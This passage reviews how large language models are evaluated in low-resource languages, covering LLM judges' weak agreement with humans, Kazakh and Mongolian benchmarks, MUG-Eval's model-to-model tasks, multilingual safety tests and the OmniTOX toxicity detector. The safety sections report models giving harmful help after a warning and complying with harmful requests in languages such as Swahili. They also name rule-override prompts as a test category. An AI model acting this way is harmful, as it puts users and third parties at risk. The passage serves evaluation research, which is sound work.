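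The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* began with 650 papers on LLM judges in the main archive of language-processing research. Researchers used a judge to grade text in a multilingual or low-resource setting in only 33 of them. In 8 of the 33, at least half of the languages were low-resource (classes 0 to 3). Six of the 8 papers deal mainly with South Asian languages, and the other two with Yoruba and Romanian. No paper includes an Indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific.

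Class 0, which has the most languages, hardly appears in the survey, which lists Slovene, Sinhala and Maasai. Slovene has plenty of text, and the survey also lists it under class 3 as "Slovenian". In Sinhala and Maasai, the judges graded only translations. So none of the 33 papers used a judge to grade advice or conversation in a class 0 language that really lacks text.

In 23 of the papers, researchers compared the judge with people or with known right answers in at least one language. In 8 they made no such check, and 3 of those 8 involved low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. Some teams checked the judge in the wrong language. One built a judge for conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

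Existing checks suggest that LLM judges rank models better than they grade single replies. Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human graders in ten Indian languages. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level), averaged 0.49 when the graders chose between two replies and 0.31 when they scored one reply at a time. It was lowest in languages such as Bengali and Odia. But GPT-4 and the human graders put about 88% of the pairs of models in the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.76), evidently because many of GPT-4's mistakes on single replies cancel out over a whole test.

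Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, had ten models score the same 500 texts in seven languages. For each language, they calculated how closely the models' scores followed the reference scores in a human-rated dataset. The first column of figures averages the published correlations of all ten models.

| Language | Average of ten judges | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
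|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| German | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| French | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Urdu | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Bengali | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Telugu | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The drop from English to Telugu is 0.10 for the strong judge and 0.18 for the weak one. Both figures probably make the judges look better than they are. Each text has the same reference score in every language, so the score doesn't reflect clumsy phrases that appear only in the Telugu version. Telugu also has far more text available than most tail languages.

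LLM judges did worse in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia that is further down the list. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared their scores with those of native speakers. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for the correctness of the Bashkir itself, and the last figure could be chance. The judges' average scores for the different models ran from 1.89 to 2.89, a narrower range than the speakers' 1.16 to 3.82. The judges can even rank models wrongly. In judging the language, they put a small version of GPT-2 above a much larger model from the Russian company Yandex, while the speakers ranked them the other way round.

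One likely reason is that models are bad at detecting mistakes. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, including Fijian, Kinyarwanda and Dzongkha, that depend on grammatical rules English doesn't have, and more than 50 models had to say which sentences were correct. The best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linguists kept the sentences that strong models found hardest, so ordinary mistakes should be easier to spot. But the models accepted bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones, so a model used as a judge will tend to give bad writing good marks.

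### Kazakh and Mongolian

*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) compares eight models in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Its 50 questions cover facts, reasoning, technical subjects, and Kazakh and Mongolian culture, and people translated them into all three languages. Each model answered every question in each language. It then answered the Kazakh and Mongolian versions again, this time with instructions to translate the question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the 2,000 replies with an answer sheet, giving up to two points each for accuracy, fluency and completeness.

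The table gives the percentage of possible points when models answered directly. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Models | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 90.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 |
| Five trained mainly on English, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 4.7 |
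| All except Aya Expanse | 91.9 | 85.6 | 83.9 |

The study's main result is that scores were 13.8 points lower in Kazakh than in English and 16.7 points lower in Mongolian. Without Aya Expanse, which often answered in Kyrgyz when asked for Kazakh, the gaps are about 6 and 8 points. Beibitkhan describes Aya Expanse as trained for more than 100 languages, but cites a paper about an older model, Aya 101. Aya Expanse officially supports 23 languages, which don't include Kazakh or Mongolian, so its failure is less surprising than Beibitkhan suggests.

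Going through English raised the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek by about 2 points in Kazakh and 4 in Mongolian, but slightly lowered the scores of the five mainly English models.

The fluency scores are hard to believe. They averaged 87.5% in Mongolian, against 100% in English. Since Aya Expanse got only 4.7% of all points in Mongolian, its fluency score can't have been above 14%, and the other seven models must have averaged at least 98%. Either those seven write nearly flawless Mongolian or the judge missed their mistakes. Beibitkhan doesn't report comparing the judge's grades with those of Mongolian speakers. The accuracy scores are more trustworthy because the judge could check the models' answers against an answer sheet. But questions that can be graded this way are more like quiz questions than requests for advice.

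### Testing writing without a judge

A tester can avoid the judge's weakness by never having it read the tail language. Burkert and colleagues had each model translate an English text into another language and back, and the judges compared the two English versions. This works only for translation, and a good final English version doesn't guarantee that the intermediate translation was good.

*MUG-Eval* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to conversation but uses no judge. Two copies of the same model each get part of the information needed for a task and have to exchange it in the target language. A simple program then checks whether they succeeded.

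In the first task, one copy of the model receives a secret word, such as "comet". A second copy sees a list of 100 words that includes it and asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions in a language such as Yoruba. It might ask whether the word is an animal, a food or something in the sky. The first copy may answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe", in English. The second copy then names a word, and the program checks whether it matches. A random guess would be right 1% of the time.

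The second task uses Belebele, the reading test. One copy of the model sees only the passage, and the other sees only the question and its four options. The second copy can ask the first up to ten yes-or-no questions to find the right option. Random guessing would score 25%.

In the third task, one copy reads a short computer program and explains it in Yoruba. The other must recreate the program from the explanation, and automatic tests check whether the new version works. The explanation may not contain more than 20 consecutive characters of the original code.

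In all three tasks, a language-identification program checks the text, and an attempt fails if it is in the wrong language. Song and colleagues tested eight models in 30 languages, ten each with high, medium and low resources. The low-resource group was Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Nepali, Sinhala, Somali, Swahili, Telugu and Yoruba. The table gives success rates for the high-resource and low-resource groups.

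| Model | Secret word, high | Secret word, low | Reading, high | Reading, low | Code, high | Code, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 45% | 77% | 59% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 50% | 69% | 54% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54% | 11% | 77% | 37% | 88% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 5% | 33% | 23% | 46% | 14% |

Qwen2.5 matches GPT-4o on the reading task in large languages but falls far behind in small ones, so the test can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in English scores. Scores on the three tasks correlate with scores on Belebele, Global MMLU and MultiQ (a test of simple questions) at 0.76 to 0.90. Some of this correlation is expected because the reading task is a version of Belebele.

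Song and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures whether communication succeeds, not how well. A bare, clumsy question scores the same as an elegant one. The two copies also share mistakes, so if a model always uses the wrong Yoruba word for "planet", its copy will probably understand it even though a Yoruba speaker won't. Pairing a model with a different one, or with a person, would be a stricter test. In the code task, the second copy also sees the first line of the program. If that line names the function "triangle_area", that copy may not need the explanation.

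The team checked 160 conversations by hand, all in English or Korean. The 2,102 languages it says the method supports are those the language-identification program can recognise. Running the tasks in a new language still requires a translated word list. The reading task also requires a passage, which Belebele has in 122 language varieties. Using passages in five large languages instead gave GPT-4o scores that correlated at only 0.60 with the originals.

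### Safety tests

A safety test checks, among other things, whether a model handles dangerous requests properly and avoids abusive or harmful replies. Most of these replies are open-ended, so grading them requires people who know the language and what counts as dangerous or insulting where it is spoken.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* reports roughly 25 dataset-language pairs for safety and toxicity, almost all in better-supported languages. That total is probably too low and may cover class 5 alone, where safety makes up 7% of the 359 pairs, or about 25. Safety also makes up 9% of the pairs in class 4. Either way, tail languages are rarely tested for safety, since class 0 has hardly any of these pairs.

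Dedicated safety tests don't cover tail languages either. *BabelSafe* (2026) lists the main multilingual ones. The largest, RTP-LX, covers 28 languages, PolyGuardPrompts covers 17, and the others cover about ten or fewer.

Developers publish even less. Of the 23 model releases in the Microsoft audit, four include multilingual safety results: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other developers tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests.

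Existing tests seem to influence what developers fix. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* cites an early test in which a model gave unsafe replies to about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili. When Marx and Dunaiski repeated the test in 2026, this weakness had largely disappeared in newer models. But a more demanding test in the same low-resource languages still produced harmful replies 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language, so the older test alone would have made the models look safer than they were.

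### The safety institutes' joint test

Government bodies have run one sizeable multilingual safety test. Singapore's AI safety institute led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The aim was to develop a shared, better way to test models across many languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

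*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The English set has 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's rules. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in total, and native speakers checked the translations. An LLM judge graded the replies, and then people did too.

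On average, human graders rated 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's as acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category.

The judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, they disagreed on 5% or less. The amount of text in a language doesn't explain the pattern, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. Differences between graders may explain some of it, because each institute graded its own languages with few people. Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw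 the same reply again. Disagreements between the judge and the graders most often arose when a model began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often accepted such replies because of the warning.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, found similar limits. Eighteen bilingual annotators graded 3,000 replies, and their agreement with the GPT-4o judge averaged 0.63 across languages on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure. That is good enough to compare average scores, but the judge will misgrade many individual replies.

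The joint test also showed how weak language skills can make a safety score misleading. Asked in Telugu whether a named man was somebody's father, one model replied with incomprehensible text about a film star. Nonsense was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and the institutes added a "not applicable" label for cases graders could not classify. A model might seem safe in a tail language because it can't write a usable answer to a dangerous request. It could become less safe as it gets better at the language, so a developer would need to repeat the test after each improvement.

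None of the ten languages is far into the tail. The institutes chose languages that their own staff knew, which left out any language without speakers at a participating institute. Taking part also doesn't give a country control over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a 2026 analysis of evaluation projects in Africa, notes that Kenya graded the Kiswahili replies and wrote that part of the report, but didn't choose the models or define the measures. The analysis found no record that Kenya had the right to repeat the test.

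### A toxicity detector for 1,600 languages

Meta's Omnilingual MT project includes OmniTOX, a program that detects toxic sentences, such as insults or incitement to violence. Alastruey and colleagues describe it as covering 1,600 languages, but report its accuracy in 30.

The figure of 1,600 languages comes from the program's first part, an encoder that turns a sentence in any of them into a list of 1,024 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar numbers whatever their language. The second part is a small network that turns those numbers into a probability that the sentence is toxic. It learned to do this from about 60,000 labelled sentences in 30 languages. About 40% of those sentences were in English or Spanish.

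The team evaluated OmniTOX by ROC AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen toxic sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. OmniTOX averaged 0.86 over the 30 languages, ranging from 0.664 to 0.972. In the worst language, it scored the harmless sentence higher in about one pair in three.

A version of the program trained only on English and Spanish still averaged 0.82 over all 30 languages, which is some evidence that the method works in languages without labelled sentences. But somebody had already collected labelled data for those 30, so the encoder probably handles them better than it handles most of the other 1,570. The method has therefore been verified in about 2% of the languages it is claimed to cover, and Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that performance in the rest "remains unvalidated".

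A detector with a good ROC AUC still needs a cut-off, the score above which a sentence counts as toxic. The best cut-off may differ between languages, so choosing it properly takes labelled sentences in each language. The test sets for the 28 smaller languages in the study had only 137 to 245 sentences each, so a few speakers could produce enough for a first check in a new language.
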